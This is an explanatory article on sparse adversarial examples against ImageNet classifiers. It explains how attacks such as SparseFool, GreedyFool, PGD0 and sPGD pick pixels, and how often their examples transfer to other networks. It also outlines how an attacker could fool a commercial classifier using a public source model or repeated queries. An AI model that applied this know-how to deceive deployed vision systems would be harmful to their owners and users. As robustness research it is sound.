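# Transfer of sparse adversarial examples between ImageNet classifiers, and the effect of the attack's confidence margin

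## What is a sparse adversarial example, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still label it as before. In a photograph, the alteration, or perturbation, is sparse if it changes only a few pixels, sometimes drastically, and dense if it changes nearly every pixel by an amount too small to notice. For example, a sparse perturbation might add a scattering of oddly coloured dots to a photograph of a dog, which may be visible but don't stop a person from recognising the dog.

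An image built to fool one network sometimes also fools another network that was not used to build it, which researchers call transfer. Dense examples transfer rather well, but sparse ones transfer much less readily. Since 2020, several groups have tried to make sparse examples transfer better.

### Logits and the logit gap

Most of this work uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard task has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. A classifier receives each photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel's red, green and blue values, so a 224×224 image contains 150,528 numbers. The classifier passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce 1,000 scores, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each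 result by their sum. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the class with the highest logit is also the most probable, and the classifier outputs it as the label.

The logit gap is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among all the other classes:

gap(x) = z_y(x) − max z_i(x), taken over every class i other than y

Here x is the image, y its true class and z_i the logit of class i. Suppose the network is given a photograph of a Chihuahua and computes a logit of 14.2 for "Chihuahua", 11.7 for "French bulldog" and less for every other class. The gap is 2.5, and since *e* to the power 2.5 is about 12, the network gives "Chihuahua" about twelve times the probability of "French bulldog". If an attacker then alters some pixels and the two logits move to 12.6 and 13.4, the gap becomes −0.8 and the label changes to "French bulldog".

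The gap is negative exactly when the label is wrong, so it is a convenient quantity for an attack to reduce. *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) and *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) both build their attacks around it. The simplest attacks stop as soon as the gap turns negative, while others continue until it is below zero by a set amount, the confidence margin κ.

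### How large is a change?

An attacker who could repaint the whole picture would have no difficulty, so every attack works under some limit on the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three measures in common use:

- The l0 norm is the number of pixels that differ between the original and the altered image.
- The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.
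- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value.

The three norms can rank the same two changes differently. Raising the red value of one pixel by 200 gives an l0 norm of 1, and l2 and l-infinity norms of 200. Raising every colour value in a 224×224 image by 1, which nobody would notice, gives an l0 norm of 50,176, an l2 norm of about 388 and an l-infinity norm of 1. The same happens with real attacks. Dong and colleagues compared their sparse attack with a standard dense one, which takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient. The dense attack altered about 87,870 pixels, none of them by more than 4 levels, while the sparse attack typically altered 27, by as much as 255. Their l2 norms were nearly equal, at 2.46 and 2.66.

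Sparse attacks keep the l0 norm small, and many of them respect a second limit as well. The amplitude limit ε is a cap on the l-infinity norm, the most that any one colour value may change. With ε = 255 there is in effect no cap, because a value can go from one end of the scale to the other. With ε = 10 it may move by about 4% of the range. (Papers that scale colour values from 0 to 1 write the same limit as 10/255.)

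When ε is smaller, the attack has to change more pixels. Against the ImageNet network Inception-v3, the median number of pixels that Dong and colleagues had to change rose from 27 at ε = 255 to 41 at ε = 100 and 222.5 at ε = 10. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) had already found that relaxing the limit beyond about 25 levels barely reduced the number of pixels their attack needed to change against a ResNet-101.

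Some studies report the number of pixels the attack changes, and others report density, the percentage of the image's pixels that it changes. Converting between the two requires the image size, which is commonly 224×224 (50,176 pixels) or 299×299 (89,401 pixels). Changing the same number of pixels gives a density 1.78 times as high in the smaller image.

| Changed pixels | Density at 224×224 | Density at 299×299 |
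|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 200 | 0.40% | 0.22% |
| 1,000 | 1.99% | 1.12% |
| 5,018 | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| 8,940 | 17.8% | 10.0% |

The lower rows are realistic. In the transfer tests in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021), every attack without an amplitude limit changed less than 1% of the pixels, while the attacks tuned for comparison at ε = 10 changed roughly 10% to 18%. Both kinds are called "sparse", but a transfer rate measured in one setting doesn't predict the rate in the other.

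Comparisons of pixel counts can also mislead when some papers report medians and others report means. At ε = 255, the median for Dong and colleagues' attack was 27 pixels but the mean was 62, because a minority of images needed far more. Modas and colleagues report medians, while Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, report means.

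Attacks also differ in how they count changes. Carlini and Wagner, like Song and Jung, count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. Some attacks count each changed colour value separately, and Croce and colleagues warn that limits on the two counts are not directly comparable. Their attack raised the error of a VGG-16 network to 98.2% when it could change 50 pixels, but to 92.8% when it could change 50 colour values.

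### From one network to another

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. Targeted attacks are much harder, especially when the example has to work on a different network. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that dense targeted examples built on a single ImageNet network almost never made another network output the target class. When He and colleagues ran a sparse attack with "vulture" as the target class, it succeeded on every image against the network it was built on, but on no more than 0.02% of images against three others. Transfer studies of sparse attacks therefore deal mainly with untargeted attacks.

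The source model is the network on which the attacker builds the example. The attacker has full access to it, including its gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the logits would change if any colour value changed slightly. The target model is the network on which the attacker then tries the finished example. These terms vary in the literature. Dong and colleagues call the network they attack directly the "target model", and other papers use the term "victim". The white-box rate is the share of images on which the attack fools the source model, and the transfer rate is the share on which it fools a given target model.

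Showing that an adversarial example transfers requires more than showing that several networks are vulnerable to the same attack. Modas and colleagues ran their attack separately on three networks, starting from the same photograph of a Chihuahua, and each network classified its altered image as a French bulldog. The changed pixels were in different places each time. These three white-box successes do not establish whether any one of the altered images would have fooled the other two networks.

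Transfer is useful in practice because the attacker needs no access to the target model. To fool a company's image classifier, an attacker can download a public network, build the examples on it and submit only the finished images. Liu and colleagues did this in 2016 to the commercial service Clarifai.com. They knew neither its model nor its training data, and its labels were quite different from ImageNet's, yet some of their images (dense ones, built on several source models at once) fooled it. Query attacks such as Sparse-RS need no source model. They submit up to 10,000 altered versions of an image to the target model, one after another, and keep each random change that lowers the logit gap. Croce and colleagues fooled a VGG-16 on every image this way by changing 150 pixels, using 171 queries on average, but the target has to return its scores for every query, and its owner may notice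 the traffic.

The same few networks appear in nearly every transfer table. The first four are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image to detect the same local patterns at every position. The accuracies are the ones Modas and colleagues report for unaltered ImageNet photographs.

- VGG-16 is a plain chain of 16 layers with trainable weights, and the least accurate of the group at 71.6%.
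- ResNet adds the input of each block of layers back to its output, which makes very deep chains trainable; the number in ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 is the number of layers, and the latter reaches 77.4%.
- DenseNet-161 feeds each layer the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block (77.7%).
- Inception-v3 runs filters of several sizes side by side, and usually takes the larger 299×299 images (77.5%).
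- Vision transformers, among them ViT, DeiT and Swin, cut the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from patches that may lie far apart.

### What does a transfer rate count?

The share of images on which the attack fools the target model depends on which images a study counts. The target model will mislabel some photographs even before the attack alters them, and studies treat those photographs in different ways.

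Suppose a target model correctly labels 720 of 1,000 photographs, roughly the accuracy of VGG-16. An attacker uses a source model to build an adversarial example from each photograph, then submits all 1,000 to the target. The target now mislabels 144 of the 720 it had labeled correctly. Of the 280 it had already mislabeled, 200 keep the same wrong label, 70 get a different wrong label, and 10 become correct by accident. These counts give four different rates.

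| What counts as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A correct label becomes wrong | the 720 labelled correctly before | 144/720 = 20.0% |
| A correct label becomes wrong | all 1,000 | 144/1,000 = 14.4% |
| The label changes in any way | all 1,000 | 224/1,000 = 22.4% |
| The label is wrong after the attack | all 1,000 | 414/1,000 = 41.4% |

Song and Jung use the first definition. Modas and colleagues use the third, which they call the "fooling rate". *STROKE* (2026) also uses the third; it describes a query attack that covers about 2% of the image, and it tests the finished examples on other networks. Croce and colleagues use the last, which they call robust error. It is a sensible measure of how badly a network does under attack, but a poor measure of transfer, because an attack that did nothing would score 28% in this example.

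Readers can sometimes tell which definition a published transfer rate uses. Modas and colleagues report a rate of 10.8% for examples built on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-101. This cannot be a plain error rate, because ResNet-101 mislabels over 22% of photographs even without an attack.

The cleanest remedy is to test only on images that every network classifies correctly before the attack. Liu and colleagues did this with five networks, reasoning that there is little point in asking whether an attack fools a network that was already wrong. This left them only 100 test images, so each image counts for a full percentage point. They report the accuracy that remains after the attack, which is the complement of the transfer rate. Dense examples built on ResNet-152 left VGG-16 correct on 19% of images, a transfer rate of 81%, though with heavy distortion of about 23 levels per colour value. He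 and colleagues applied the remedy only partly, using 5,000 photographs on which every network had a clean accuracy above 90%. On such a set, the choice between the first definition and either of the last two can change a rate by at most ten points, which is still a lot when the rates themselves are often below 20%.

A study must also choose whether to count every example the attack produced or only those that fooled the source model. This hardly matters for attacks that search afresh on each image, because their white-box success rates are close to 100%. It matters more for attacks in which a trained network outputs the perturbation in a single pass. In Song and Jung's tests, these attacks fooled the source on 75% to 88% of images, and their transfer rates include the examples that failed to fool it.

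## How do sparse attacks choose pixels, and when do they stop?

A sparse attack has to find a few pixels, and new colours for them, that together push the logit gap below zero. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, as Modas and colleagues point out. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A 224×224 image contains about 10^99 different sets of 27 pixels, and each set would need its own search for the right colours. Testing pixels one at a time doesn't help much, because a network isn't linear. Two pixels that have no effect separately may change the label together, and a pixel that looks promising may become useless once another has changed.

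Practical attacks therefore look for a good set of pixels, which may not be the best one. The four attacks described here perturb each image separately, using the source model's gradients. SparseFool and GreedyFool try to change as few pixels as possible, while PGD0 and sPGD fix the number of pixels in advance and search for the most damaging change within that limit.

### Replacing the count with a sum

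Attacks commonly avoid the problem by minimising the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the colour values. The l1 norm grows steadily with the size of each change, whereas the number of changed pixels jumps by one as soon as a pixel changes at all and so has no useful gradient. Minimising the l1 norm under linear constraints is a convex problem, meaning that any local minimum is also the global minimum, and standard methods solve such problems quickly.

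Minimising the l1 norm also tends to give sparse answers. Suppose the logit gap must fall by 40, and each unit of change lowers it by 5 in one colour value and by 4 in another. Changing only the steeper value takes 8 units, changing only the other takes 10, and changing both takes a total between 8 and 10, so the l1 solution changes only the steeper value. Minimising the Euclidean distance would change both, by about 4.9 and 3.9 units, because one large change adds more to the sum of squares than two moderate ones. Under some conditions the l1 solution also changes the fewest values, but this is not guaranteed for a deep network.

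### A six-pixel example

Imagine an image of six grey pixels, with values from 0 to 10, and a linear classifier with two classes. Its logit gap is

gap = 5x₁ − 4x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ + x₅ − x₆ + 29

For an image with the values 1, 4, 9, 5, 8 and 3, the gap is 40. The gradient of the gap with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight, so an attacker lowers the gap by darkening pixels with positive weights and brightening pixels with negative weights, as far as the scale allows.

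| Pixel | Value | Weight | Room to move | Largest possible fall in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +5 | down by 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | up by 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 9 | +3 | down by 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 5 | −2 | up by 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | +1 | down by 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | −1 | up by 7 | 7 |

A greedy attacker takes the pixel with the steepest gradient, moves it as far as it will go, checks the label and repeats:

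1. Pixel 1 has the largest weight but can only fall from 1 to 0. The gap drops to 35.
2. Pixel 2 rises from 4 to 10, and the gap drops to 11.
3. Pixel 3 falls from 9 to 0. The gap is now −16 and the label flips.

The attack changed three pixels, but pixel 1 was unnecessary. If the attacker restores it, the gap rises only to −11 and the label stays wrong. Restoring pixel 2 or pixel 3 as well would make the gap positive again. No single pixel can lower the gap by 40, so two is the minimum.

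The attacker could have found this minimum in one step by sorting the last column of the table, because the classifier is linear and each pixel has the same effect whatever the values of the others. In a deep network, the gradient changes every time a pixel is altered, so there is no fixed list of effects to sort.

### SparseFool

Modas and colleagues first tried to adapt DeepFool, a dense attack from 2016. DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current image, moves to the nearest point where that approximation would change the label, and repeats until the network's prediction changes. It stops very close to the decision boundary, the surface where the true class and another class have equal logits.

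DeepFool becomes a sparse attack if it uses the l1 norm to find the nearest decision boundary. On VGG-16, this version fooled the network on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 pixels at 224×224. However, it did not keep colour values between 0 and 255. When Modas and colleagues clipped the finished images to that range, the success rate fell to 13%, and clipping during the search did no better. Clipping has little effect on dense attacks, because their changes are tiny and few cross the limits, but a sparse attack depends entirely on its changes to a handful of pixels.

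SparseFool therefore uses DeepFool only to locate the boundary, and handles the limits itself:

1. It runs ordinary DeepFool, with Euclidean distance, from the current image. The end point serves as a point on the boundary.
2. At that point it computes the gradient of the wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit. This gives the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The point and the normal define a plane that stands in for the boundary.
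3. It finds the largest entry of the normal, ignoring signs. This entry belongs to one colour value of one pixel, and SparseFool changes that value by the amount that would reach the plane on its own.
4. It clips the value to the permitted range. If the image hasn't reached the plane, SparseFool sets this colour value aside and goes back to step 3 with the next largest entry.
5. Once the image reaches the plane, SparseFool checks the network's label. If the label hasn't changed, it starts again at step 1 from the altered image.

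The plane is a reasonable approximation of the decision boundary because the boundary is nearly flat close to a photograph. The boundary curves further away, so an image that reaches the plane may still be classified correctly. In that case, step 5 starts another round.

In the six-pixel example, the boundary is already a plane. Pixel 1 would have to fall by 8 for the image to reach it, but can fall by only 1. Pixel 2 would then have to rise by 8.75, but can rise by only 6. Pixel 3 then has to fall by 3.67, which it can do, ending at 5.33. The gap is now exactly zero, so the image is on the boundary but not past it.

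To get past it, SparseFool aims beyond the boundary by an overshoot factor λ. If x is the current image and x_B the boundary point from step 1, the plane now passes through

x + λ(x_B − x), with λ ≥ 1

so λ = 1 puts the plane at the boundary, and λ = 1.5 puts it half as far again from the image. In the example, λ = 1.5 means aiming for a gap of −20. Pixels 1, 2 and 3 can only bring it to −16 between them, so the attack must change pixel 4 too. Modas and colleagues found the same trade-off on Inception-v3. Values of λ near 1 gave sparser perturbations, but fooled the network on fewer images and needed more rounds, while larger values often finished in one round at the cost of more pixels. The overshoot factor differs from a confidence margin because it stretches a distance in the image and sets no target for the final logits. SparseFool still stops at the first wrong label.

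SparseFool changed the label on every image for all four ImageNet networks that Modas and colleagues tested. The median share of changed pixels ranged from 0.14% on Inception-v3 to 0.29% on DenseNet-161, and the attack took 5 to 10 seconds per image. As a control, they set the same number of randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255. This changed the label on only 9.6% to 18.2% of images, so the choice of pixels matters.

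SparseFool still changes considerably more pixels than necessary. Modas and colleagues compared it with the one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images in ten classes. To fool a VGG-19, the search needed to change a median of 0.15% of the pixels, between one and two, while SparseFool needed 1.07%, about eleven. The search took 103 seconds per image, compared with 0.34 seconds for SparseFool, and they didn't try it on ImageNet.

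### GreedyFool

SparseFool ranks the colour values by the gradient at the boundary point, and changes each chosen value only once within a round, as if their effects were additive. Dong and colleagues designed GreedyFool to avoid both simplifications. It recomputes the gradient at the altered image in every round and keeps adjusting the pixels it has already chosen.

It has two stages. The increasing stage starts with no pixels selected and repeats these steps:

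1. Compute the gradient of the logit gap at the current image.
2. Multiply each pixel's gradient by a weight that is lower where a change would be easier to see.
3. Select the k unselected pixels with the largest results.
4. Move all the selected pixels, old and new, a step in the direction that lowers the gap, and clip them to the amplitude limit ε.
5. Stop if the label is wrong.

When ε is 128 or more, the attack adds one pixel per round (k = 1). When ε is smaller, Dong and colleagues save time by increasing k by one each round, so the attack has added 210 pixels after 20 rounds.

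Step 4 changes each colour value in proportion to its gradient. Many dense attacks use only the gradient's sign and change every value by the same amount, which works nearly as well for them. When Dong and colleagues tried that in GreedyFool at ε = 10, the mean number of changed pixels rose from 537 to 1,149. They suggest that a dense attack on a 299×299 image can tolerate small errors in many colour values because it combines the effects of about 268,000 of them, whereas a sparse attack changes only about 1,600.

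The reducing stage removes pixels that turned out to be unnecessary. It restores the selected pixel with the smallest change to its original value, then tries the remaining changes at every strength from 1 level up to ε. If any of these versions still fools the network, GreedyFool leaves the pixel restored and keeps the weakest version that works. Otherwise it reapplies the pixel's change and marks the pixel as necessary. The stage normally ends when every remaining pixel is marked as necessary. In the six-pixel example, pixel 1 has the smallest change, so GreedyFool removes it first.

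The weights in step 2 come from a distortion map, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how visible a change would be. GreedyFool never selects the 30% of pixels with the highest values, and gives full weight to the 25% with the lowest. Dong and colleagues produced the map by training a generator network together with a discriminator. The generator's map controls where random noise of up to 8 levels is added to a photograph, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the noisy photographs from clean ones. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper listed as a weakness that producing the map this way requires training on the same dataset the attack will use.

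Hiding the changes costs pixels. Dong and colleagues measured the contribution of each part at ε = 10 against Inception-v3, and trained a separate classifier to detect the altered images, for which 50% accuracy would be guesswork:

| Version of GreedyFool | Mean changed pixels | Median changed pixels | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing stage only | 537 | 188 | 75.7% |
| With the reducing stage | 427 | 161 | 75.4% |
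| With the distortion map | 607 | 243.5 | 68.5% |
| With both | 552 | 222.5 | 67.9% |

The reducing stage cuts the mean by about 20% without the map, but by only 9% with it. The full version still needs only about a third as many pixels as SparseFool, whose median is 615 at ε = 10 and 80.5 at ε = 255. The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper by Dong and colleagues called the testing against earlier sparse attacks incomplete and said that a limit on iterations had artificially weakened some of those attacks. It also said that the rebuttal had dealt with many of the concerns.

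### PGD0

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard dense attack, into a sparse attack called PGD0. PGD repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the network's loss, then projects the image onto the set of permitted images, which means moving to the nearest one. The loss here is the cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the true class falls. In PGD0, the permitted images are those that differ from the original in at most a fixed number of pixels, called the pixel budget.

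Each iteration begins with a dense step, in which every colour value moves in proportion to its gradient. The projection then clips all the values to the valid range and computes a gain for each pixel:

gain = (distance from the original to the unclipped value)² − (distance from the clipped to the unclipped value)²

with the squares summed over the three colour values. The gain measures how much closer the projected image stays to the unclipped one if the pixel keeps its clipped value instead of returning to its original colour. PGD0 keeps the pixels with the largest gains, up to the budget, and restores all the others.

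Restoring pixels in this way can leave the attack stuck on the wrong ones. Take the six-pixel image with a budget of two. Suppose each step moves each pixel by a fifth of its weight, so that pixel 1 moves by 1, pixel 2 by 0.8 and pixel 3 by 0.6. The projection keeps the changes to pixels 1 and 2 and resets pixel 3. In the next iteration, pixel 2 adds to its earlier change, while pixel 3 starts again from its original value and is reset again. The attack ends with pixels 1 and 2 at their limits and the gap at 11, although changing pixels 2 and 3 would have brought the gap to −11 and flipped the label. Steps ten times as long would have found the right pair here in one iteration. Croce and Hein ran the attack from ten random starting points, which makes it less likely that every run gets stuck this way.

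PGD0 uses its whole pixel budget, even when fewer pixels would be enough. The projection leaves part of the budget unused only when fewer pixels than the budget allows have a positive gain, which is unlikely when nearly every pixel has some gradient. Croce and Hein note this behaviour in σ-PGD, a version that hides its changes in areas where neighbouring pixels already differ, and Dong and colleagues object that PGD0 wastes many pixels for the same reason. A single run also doesn't show how many pixels must change in a given image. Croce and Hein had to repeat the attack at ten different budgets to measure how accuracy falls as the budget grows, whereas one run of SparseFool gives the whole curve.

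Croce and Hein found SparseFool more successful than PGD0, but Dong and colleagues found the opposite. With a budget of 100 pixels, Croce and Hein report success rates of 39.3% for PGD0 and 49.4% for SparseFool on 89 images, against a ResNet-50 that sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. With the same budget, Dong and colleagues report 78.8% for PGD0, 56.0% for SparseFool and 82.9% for GreedyFool on 5,000 images, against an ordinary Inception-v3. The networks, classes and number of images all differ, so neither ranking holds in general.

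### sPGD

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, argue that PGD0 is very likely to get caught in local maxima of the loss, as in the example above. Their attack, sPGD, separates the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. It writes the perturbation as the product of two arrays:

perturbation = colour changes × mask

The first array stores a colour change for every pixel in the image. The mask contains a 1 for each pixel the attack alters and a 0 everywhere else, with no more ones than the pixel budget allows. Pixels marked 0 keep their original colours, but the first array still stores a change for them.

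Each iteration of sPGD updates both the colour changes and the mask. It moves the colour changes by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, keeping them within the valid range. The mask's entries are either 0 or 1, so sPGD can't adjust them in small steps. Instead, it keeps a continuous score for each pixel, updates the scores by gradient ascent, and sets the mask to 1 for the pixels with the highest scores.

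The gradient for a pixel's score contains the product of its stored colour change and the gradient of the loss at that pixel. This product estimates how much the loss would rise if the pixel entered the mask, and it accounts for how far the pixel's colour can change. In the six-pixel example, once the stored changes have reached their limits, the products are proportional to the last column of the table: 5 for pixel 1, 24 for pixel 2 and 27 for pixel 3. If all the scores start equal, those of pixels 2 and 3 rise fastest, and these two pixels fill a budget of two.

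For this to work, the pixels outside the mask need sensible changes in store, and the two variants of sPGD treat them differently:

- The projected variant updates the stored changes only for pixels in the mask. It refines the present selection well, but leaves the other pixels with whatever random values they started with.
- The unprojected variant updates the stored changes for every pixel. It weights each gradient by the pixel's score after squeezing the score between 0 and 1, but since the step uses only the gradient's sign, all pixels move equally far. This helps the search to find new pixels.

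The mask can still get stuck, because small changes in the scores usually don't change their order. If the mask stays the same for three iterations while the network still classifies the image correctly, sPGD replaces the scores with random ones and continues.

Neither variant of sPGD is always better, so Zhong and Liu use both when they test a network. They allowed 20 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 and measured the share of images that the network still labelled correctly. For an ordinary ResNet-18, this was 17.5% under SparseFool, 0.4% under PGD0 and zero under either variant of sPGD. For a similar network trained with dense adversarial examples, it was 52.6% under SparseFool, 25.2% under PGD0, 15.6% under unprojected sPGD and 9.0% under projected sPGD. On another such network, the unprojected variant did slightly better, leaving 8.5% correct compared with 9.1% for the projected one. A fixed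 limit puts SparseFool at a disadvantage because it may need 25 pixels for an image when the test allows 20. Zhong and Liu note that neither SparseFool nor GreedyFool strictly limits the number of pixels.

### Stopping at the boundary or spending a budget

| Attack | Number of changed pixels | When the search stops |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | varies with the image | at the first wrong label |
| GreedyFool (default) | varies with the image | at the first wrong label, after which it removes unnecessary pixels |
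| PGD0 | fixed in advance | after a set number of iterations |
| sPGD | fixed in advance | at the first wrong label, or after a set number of iterations |

SparseFool and default GreedyFool leave the image just past the source model's boundary. GreedyFool's reducing stage moves the image back towards the boundary after the increasing stage has crossed it, by restoring some pixels and weakening the remaining changes. In the six-pixel example, restoring pixel 1 raises the gap from −16 to −11, and weakening the other two changes by about a fifth would bring it almost to zero. The source model still misclassifies the image, but a target model with a slightly different boundary may well classify it correctly.

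PGD0 can end with a much more negative gap. With a budget of four pixels and the same short steps as before, it first makes the gap negative in the seventh iteration, at −5.6. It keeps going, and by the fifteenth iteration all four pixels are at their limits and the gap is −26. Given the same budget, sPGD also changes four pixels, but it stops as soon as the label is wrong. A larger pixel budget therefore doesn't guarantee a more negative gap. GreedyFool can control the gap directly through the confidence margin κ in its loss. Dong and colleagues set κ to zero by default.

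## Do sparse examples made on one ImageNet network fool another?

At their default settings, SparseFool and GreedyFool usually fail against any network except the one they attacked. In 2018, Modas and colleagues tested SparseFool on 4,000 randomly selected ImageNet photographs. They attacked VGG-16, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161, then gave each network the images built on the other two. The attack always fooled its source network, but the transfer rates, counting any change of label as a success, ranged from 8.2% to 28.2%.

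Modas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations are "mostly network dependent", though they also saw some similarities between networks. In photographs of animals, the changed pixels clustered around the head whichever network SparseFool attacked, but their arrangement differed between networks. The researchers took the partial transfer as a sign that the networks rely on some of the same features.

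### Would random pixels do as well?

Bright and dark dots scattered over a photograph may change a target network's label even if they are placed at random. Judging how much of the transfer comes from SparseFool's choice of pixels therefore requires knowing how often random dots change the label. Modas and colleagues ran a control on each network that gives a rough idea, in which they set randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255. The table compares the results with the transfer rates.

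| Source | Target | Transfer rate | Random control on the target | Control scaled to the source's pixel count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 10.3% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 | 8.2% | 14.5% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-101 | VGG-16 | 25.3% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-101 | DenseNet-161 | 12.1% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | VGG-16 | 28.2% | 18.2% | 29.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | ResNet-101 | 17.5% | 13.2% | 16.6% |

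Three of the six transfer rates are below the control, but the control changed a different number of pixels, so this doesn't mean that SparseFool's pixels are worse than random ones. Modas and colleagues based the control's number on the median that SparseFool needs against each network, which is 0.18% of the image for VGG-16, 0.23% for ResNet-101 and 0.29% for DenseNet-161. A typical example built on VGG-16 therefore changes about 90 pixels, while the control on DenseNet-161 changed the equivalent of about 145. In all six rows, the images with more changed pixels have the higher rate.

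The last column roughly corrects for this by scaling the control's rate to the source's median, assuming that the rate rises in proportion to the number of changed pixels. For examples going from VGG-16 to DenseNet-161, the scaled rate is 14.5% × 0.18/0.29 = 9.0%. Every scaled rate is within about two percentage points of the actual transfer rate. By this estimate, SparseFool's pixels fool a second network about as often as the same number of random ones would, although they fool the source every time.

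The estimate is crude, partly because Modas and colleagues ran the control at only one pixel count per network, which leaves the assumption of proportional growth untested. The control also made the same number of changes to every image, whereas SparseFool changes few pixels in easy images and many in hard ones. It also placed the red, green and blue changes independently, so it may alter three separate pixels where SparseFool alters all three values of one pixel. A better control would move the changed pixels of each adversarial example to random positions and test the result on the same target network.

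Even so, the control weakens the case for shared features. Transfer rates of 8% to 28% would be good evidence that two networks have something in common if random dots had almost no effect, but their effect is about as large.

It also offers a simpler explanation for their observation that examples transfer better from larger networks to smaller ones. The rates in the table are indeed highest when VGG-16 is the target. But VGG-16 is also the network that random pixels disturb most, even though its control changed the fewest pixels. The two deeper networks take more pixels to fool, so the examples built on them also carry more noise. These two facts could produce the pattern without any features shared between large and small networks.

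### A larger comparison

He and colleagues posted a broader comparison in 2021 and published it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2022. They made adversarial examples from 5,000 photographs using two source models, Inception-v3 at 299×299 and ResNet-50 at 224×224. They tested each example on the other source model, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161, and ran the whole experiment at both ε = 255 and ε = 10.

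Their aim was to compare three per-image attacks (PGD0, SparseFool and GreedyFool) with a generator attack of their own. They ran SparseFool and GreedyFool with the settings from the original papers, and again with settings tuned so that the attacks changed about as many pixels as the generator. They gave PGD0 a similar pixel budget. With the original settings and ε = 255, SparseFool and GreedyFool had these results:

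| Source | Attack | Density | White-box rate | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | SparseFool | 0.26% | 99.90% | source | 7.34% | 14.24% | 5.04% |
| Inception-v3 | GreedyFool | 0.11% | 100% | source | 2.16% | 5.38% | 1.38% |
| ResNet-50 | SparseFool | 0.41% | 98.74% | 21.56% | source | 25.34% | 9.90% |
| ResNet-50 | GreedyFool | 0.22% | 100% | 2.52% | source | 8.88% | 1.80% |

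GreedyFool is better than SparseFool at attacking the source model, fooling it on every image with about half as many changed pixels. But SparseFool's examples transfer 2.6 to 8.6 times as often, with the largest difference for examples made on ResNet-50 and tested on Inception-v3. He et al. concluded that the best white-box attacks tend to find examples that change the fewest pixels but don't transfer.

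The number of pixels may not be the only reason, because GreedyFool's reducing stage also moves the image back towards the source network's decision boundary, which SparseFool doesn't do. The default results don't separate the effect of having fewer pixels from that of stopping closer to the boundary.

Density alone is a poor guide to transfer. At ε = 10, the two attacks had to change more of the image (0.55% to 1.65%), but their default transfer rates were all 9.1% or lower. The lowest was 0.58%, for GreedyFool examples made on Inception-v3 and tested on VGG-16. He and colleagues' rates appear to exclude all or nearly all photographs that VGG-16 already mislabelled, because a rate this low would otherwise require the network to be over 99% accurate on the unaltered set.

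The two studies agree closely where they overlap. In both, SparseFool examples built on a ResNet fooled VGG-16 on 25.3% of images, although Modas and colleagues used ResNet-101 and He and colleagues used ResNet-50. GreedyFool's transfer rates are all well below those of the random-pixel control, but this comparison is harder to interpret because He and colleagues ran no random control and used photographs that the networks mostly classify correctly. Random dots would probably change fewer labels on such a set.

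Song and Jung got a similar result in 2026, when four per-image attacks on ResNet-50 averaged at most 20.27% transfer across five convolutional networks. Transfer was higher on the small images of CIFAR-10, where Zhong and Liu tested sPGD with a limit of 20 pixels, about 2% of the image. Between 40.0% and 56.7% of its examples transferred between a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18. But the attack fooled its own source network on only 50.8% to 64.9% of images in that test, so the high transfer rates don't come from a strong white-box attack.

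### Vultures and bubbles

For their targeted tests, He and colleagues chose two target classes at random, "vulture" and "bubble", and ran PGD0 and GreedyFool on Inception-v3 with ε = 255. They left out SparseFool because it is untargeted.

| Target class | Attack | Density | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vulture | PGD0 | 0.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
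| vulture | GreedyFool | 0.49% | 100% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| bubble | PGD0 | 0.56% | 0.00% | 2.25% | 6.50% | 0.38% |
| bubble | GreedyFool | 0.42% | 99.90% | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.06% |

GreedyFool's "vulture" examples worked almost only on the source, and PGD0's did not work even there.

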